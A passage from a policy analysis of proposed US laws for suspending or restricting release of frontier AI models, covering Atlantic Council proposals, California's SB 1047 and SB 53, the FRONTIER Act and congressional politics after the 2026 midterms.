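The more serious objection is that Commerce may be unable to prove the danger until the harm has happened. Baker Botts points out that no incident disclosed by the leading developers has caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. Commerce would have to argue from tests, and a sceptical judge might treat the lack of past disasters as evidence that the danger is speculative. Congress could reduce this problem with a rebuttable presumption, for example that a model poses a sufficient risk if it completes certain attacks without human help. Commerce would then have to prove a test result, and the developer could reply with evidence that its safeguards prevent such attacks.

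The Atlantic Council proposes a check that doesn't depend on a judge. Before suspending public access to a model, the government would have to make a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm" and send it to the commerce and intelligence committees in both chambers of Congress within 48 hours. The suspension would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence. CAISI would assess the model, and Commerce's export bureau could act only on CAISI's written finding.

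The expiry date is the best part of this proposal, because officials must justify a suspension again when it expires, even if the developer can't prove that the model is safe. The FRONTIER Act has a similar requirement every 90 days. But "ongoing harm" is too demanding a standard for an emergency power, since officials could not act on the evaluator's warning until attackers had begun using the model. Replacing that standard with a finding of serious and imminent risk would leave the rest of the proposal intact.

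The Atlantic Council warns that developers may stop sharing information with CAISI if that information could lead to a suspension, a risk that applies to all these plans. The Council therefore doesn't want the thresholds for review to depend on what companies volunteer. Mandatory testing would address this more fully, because a developer could not avoid bad test results by staying out of the programme.

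### What the states tried first

In 2024, California considered a rule closer to default-deny in its bill SB 1047. The early text let a developer avoid many duties by making a "positive safety determination", meaning it could reasonably exclude the possibility that its model had, or would soon have, a hazardous capability. A developer that couldn't do this had to add safeguards and hold back the model if an unreasonable risk remained. The final text dropped the determination and required reasonable care to prevent unreasonable risks of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, partly because it singled out models by size and cost rather than by how people used them.

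The state laws that followed, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315, require less and rely mainly on disclosure and audits. Under SB 53, for example, a large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it, but does not need approval to release a model. California could penalise a developer by showing that it released a model it had promised to withhold, without proving that the model was dangerous. This is much easier to prove, but it gives a developer a reason to promise little in its framework.

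The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in these areas. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office (2026) lists all three state laws as examples of what the clause targets. The bill would also bar states from requiring developers to get outside approval on a model's catastrophic risks before release, so no state could revive the stricter approach. States could still regulate how people use AI and protect minors.

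### After the midterm elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They take control in January. President Trump has resisted measures that might slow the industry. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so if every member voted, Democrats would need at most 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate.

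Lieu wants Congress to pass the AI Kill Switch Act before the new members arrive, but the bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee in late November. Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. Her version would replace only state laws that are weaker than the federal rules. She published a summary on 19 November, but Broadband Breakfast reported a week later that the bill text had not been published.

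Some members of Congress want to restrict advanced AI without waiting for evidence about a particular model. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September that would ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). During the pause, a developer could not get permission to continue, even with excellent evidence of safety.

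AP reported on 4 December that lawmakers had not agreed on the core of a federal law or on whether it should override state rules. Until they do, the federal government can ask a developer to hold back a model, or try to block its release under a law written for another purpose.
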